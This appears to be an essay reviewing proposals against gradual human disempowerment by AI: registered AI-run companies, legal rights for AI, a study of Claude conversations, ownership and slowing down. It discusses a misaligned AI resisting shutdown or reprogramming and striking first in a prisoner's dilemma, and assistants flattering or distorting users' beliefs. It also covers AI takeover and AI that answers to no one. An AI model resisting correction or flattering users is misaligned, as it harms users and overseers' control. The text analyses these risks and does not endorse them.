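Nobody can tax or punish an AI that has split into many copies and disappeared. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a system that would solve this by requiring any AI that does business with the public to act through a registered company, which people would own and AI would run. Every contract or payment would carry a digital certificate identifying the company, so that a court could find the owner and a government could tax the company or confiscate its assets.

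They also consider the objection that these companies would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating wealth. They answer that governments could tax the companies and share out the money, and that people could still vote and regulate AI. But Duvenaud disputes whether votes would still have any force.

### Whether legal rights for AI would keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the same authors, go further in a law review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that people would be safer if capable AI systems whose goals differ from people's could own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Under today's law such an AI belongs to a company, which would want to switch it off or reprogram it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and each side then does best by striking first.

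This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each have a reason to attack although both would be better off at peace. The numbers below are only an illustration. In each pair, the first is what people get and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 5 instead of 3 if they don't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if they do. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

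Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening an AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off would not help much either, since people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful. Even a peace treaty would be unenforceable, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

They propose ordinary trade instead. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, and billions of such deals would make peace far more valuable than victory. If trade added 10 to each side's payoff from peace, both would get 13, while attacking a peaceful partner would yield only 5. Peace would still require some trust, because a side that expected an attack would do better to attack as well.

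This protection depends on the AI gaining something from trade with people. If that trade were worth only 1 to the AI, it would get 4 from peace and 5 from attacking, so it would attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage may give people something to offer for longer than many expect. But, as with the translator, an AI may gain nothing from a trade if dealing with people costs more than their work is worth. Legal rights for AI would therefore work best while people were still needed and would offer little protection afterwards.

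The proposal also conflicts with Davidson's argument about ownership. He expects income to go to people because AI will own nothing, and he names property rights for AI as one way that could change. If AI systems could keep what they earned, they might eventually own most of the economy, unless governments taxed them heavily.

### Whom aligned AI would serve

Davidson thinks that failing to hand decisions over to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Whether he is right depends on which people the AI serves. An AI that reliably did what the head of a company wanted would protect only that person. Even an AI that was supposed to serve its user might tell him what he enjoyed hearing rather than do what was good for him.

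Some evidence about this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain then worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Duvenaud is a co-author. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm a man's delusion that the government is watching him, tell a woman that her boyfriend is a narcissist, or write a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

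To protect users' privacy, AI read the conversations and the researchers saw only summaries. One Claude model discarded the irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard for a four-level scale, since "moderate" would count as agreeing with "severe".

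Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

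The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018%, a user had done something against their own values, such as sending a message they then regretted. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret taking an assistant's advice do not always come back to say so.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. Among conversations that received user feedback, these also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of users sending feedback may have changed. Companies may make this worse if they train AI to win approval. Sharma and his co-authors tested a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher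 score.

Davidson hopes that people will copy those who use AI well, because those it exploits will visibly do badly. These results bear on that hope, since most users who had adopted false beliefs seemed to go on believing them. But the study covers individuals, who can close the app and ask a friend. It does not measure whether people are losing influence over companies or governments. People could lose that influence, for example if their votes stopped mattering, even while using an excellent assistant every day.

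Davidson also argues that half-aligned AI would not last long. If AI systems were aligned enough to help with alignment research, millions of them working at high speed would soon make their successors better aligned. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage it, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. This argument is plausible for faults that engineers want to fix, but flattery may persist because customers like it and companies profit from it.

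### AI that answers to no person

If self-sufficient AI answered to nobody, most of these protections would depend on the AI itself. Shares would have value only if the machines running the company paid dividends to people, and elections would matter only if the AI carried out the results.

Arbel and colleagues suggest that AI-run companies would gain from trade and order, and so would help to stop any AI that broke the rules. People might then be safe because no AI would have reason to weaken the system that protected its own property. The history of settler colonies is a reason not to rely on this. British settlers in Australia enforced strict property laws against one another, but the country's highest court did not accept until 1992 that Aboriginal people had owned land before the settlers came.

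The other possibility is that the AI would care about people. Parents provide for children who can't make them do it, and engineers might build an AI that cared for humanity as reliably. People's protection would then depend almost entirely on alignment. The AI would have to be aligned with people in general, since one that followed a dead billionaire's instructions would also answer to no living person. The engineers might have only one chance to get it right, because nobody could correct such an AI afterwards without its consent.

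### Living on gifts

If a few people controlled the AI, they could feed everyone else at very little cost to themselves:

share of output needed = number of people × yearly cost per person ÷ total output

At about $4 a day, feeding eight billion people would cost roughly $12 trillion a year, about a tenth of what the world produces now. If output grew a hundredfold and food prices stayed the same, the share would fall to a tenth of 1%. One owner in a hundred could pay for it if each gave away a tenth of an average owner's income. If competition for land made food ten times as expensive, feeding everyone would still take 1% of the larger output. Giving every person $20,000 a year would take about 1.3% of it.

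So everyone would starve only if nearly all the owners were indifferent, or if someone stopped the generous ones from giving. Mass starvation under human control is therefore less likely than the argument about incentives alone would imply. This is much less reassuring if nobody controls the AI, because there might be no generous owners.

Depending on gifts is insecure, even when they cost the giver little. The United States used to spend about 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid. In early 2025, a new administration cancelled more than 80% of the main aid agency's programmes within two months of taking office. People in other countries who relied on those programmes for food or HIV medicine had no vote in American elections and nothing they could withhold in response.

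A donor can also attach conditions. He might feed only people who praised him or had no more than one child, and people with no other income would have to agree. His heirs might be less generous than he was. A donor who wanted to make people secure could give them land, solar panels and robots outright instead of a monthly payment. They would then have a fallback of their own, as long as someone stopped others from taking it.

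### Keeping people needed, spreading ownership and slowing down

One way to avoid relying on gifts is to make sure people are still needed. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, much as Acemoglu does. This could help as long as a person working with AI did better than AI alone. After that, any company or country that kept people in the work would be at a disadvantage.

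A government could also reserve jobs for people by law, but most such jobs would give them little bargaining power. If clients need a notary's stamp only because the law requires it, parliament can remove that need by changing the law. A technician has more bargaining power if an army's AI physically cannot be updated unless she turns her key. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that people should have to deliberate over the most important government decisions, partly because they lose abilities they do not use. Davidson would object that if AI were both aligned and far more capable than people, this would be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

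Spreading ownership is more promising if a few people control the AI, and governments have tried it with other assets. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Alaska instead puts part of its oil money into a fund that residents cannot sell. It has paid each of them a yearly dividend since 1982, which has kept the benefits widely spread. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court ruled that he was allowed to, though Alaskans could still vote him out.

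Some proposals would give everyone access to powerful AI as well as income from it. Davidson suggests that an AI representing each citizen's political interests could solve many oversight problems. Such an AI would help people understand what a government was doing and organise against it. It would not make them equal to an owner with a million times as much computing power, and they would still need some way to make the government respond.

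Slowing the transition would give people time to put these protections in place while they still had bargaining power, and would give researchers more time to work on alignment. It is the only one of these proposals that would help much against AI that nobody controlled. It would also delay new medicines and cheaper goods, and a country that slowed down alone might let another develop advanced AI first. If people did not use the delay to secure ownership or improve alignment, it would only postpone the same outcome.

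### Whether people could fix the problems as they appeared

Davidson's most practical objection is that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. An AI takeover or a coup might be over before anyone could respond, but gradual disempowerment would by definition be slow. People could watch it begin, understand it much better than they do now, and use AI to help them deal with it. They would also have a strong reason to act if they were all losing power.

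People have sometimes solved global problems this way. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed two years later to limit the chemicals responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering. But ozone loss did not weaken the governments that had to respond to it, whereas people who were losing their influence over institutions would also be losing their means of fixing the problem.

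Sahoo argues that this loss could become irreversible before most people noticed it. Each time an institution lets AI make a decision because people are too slow, its staff get less practice, and eventually nobody there can tell whether the AI is wrong. There is some evidence that people lose skills this way. In 2013 American aviation regulators urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because heavy use of autopilot could erode their skills. But pilots got that warning in time, and airlines can retrain them. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. Those figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real institutions.

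To respond in time, people would also need a way to detect the problem early. Duvenaud says that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is helping to develop an index of gradual disempowerment. It is not obvious what the index should measure. Employment could fall because people had lost their influence or because they were rich enough to retire, and election turnout could stay high long after elections had stopped deciding anything.

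People who saw the problem clearly might still wait too long to bargain. In the example of the ruler and his people, he would have lost 38 of his 58 units if they had refused all cooperation before AI, but only 3 of his 993 afterwards. They would have had a much better chance of getting shares in the AI while he still needed the harvest.
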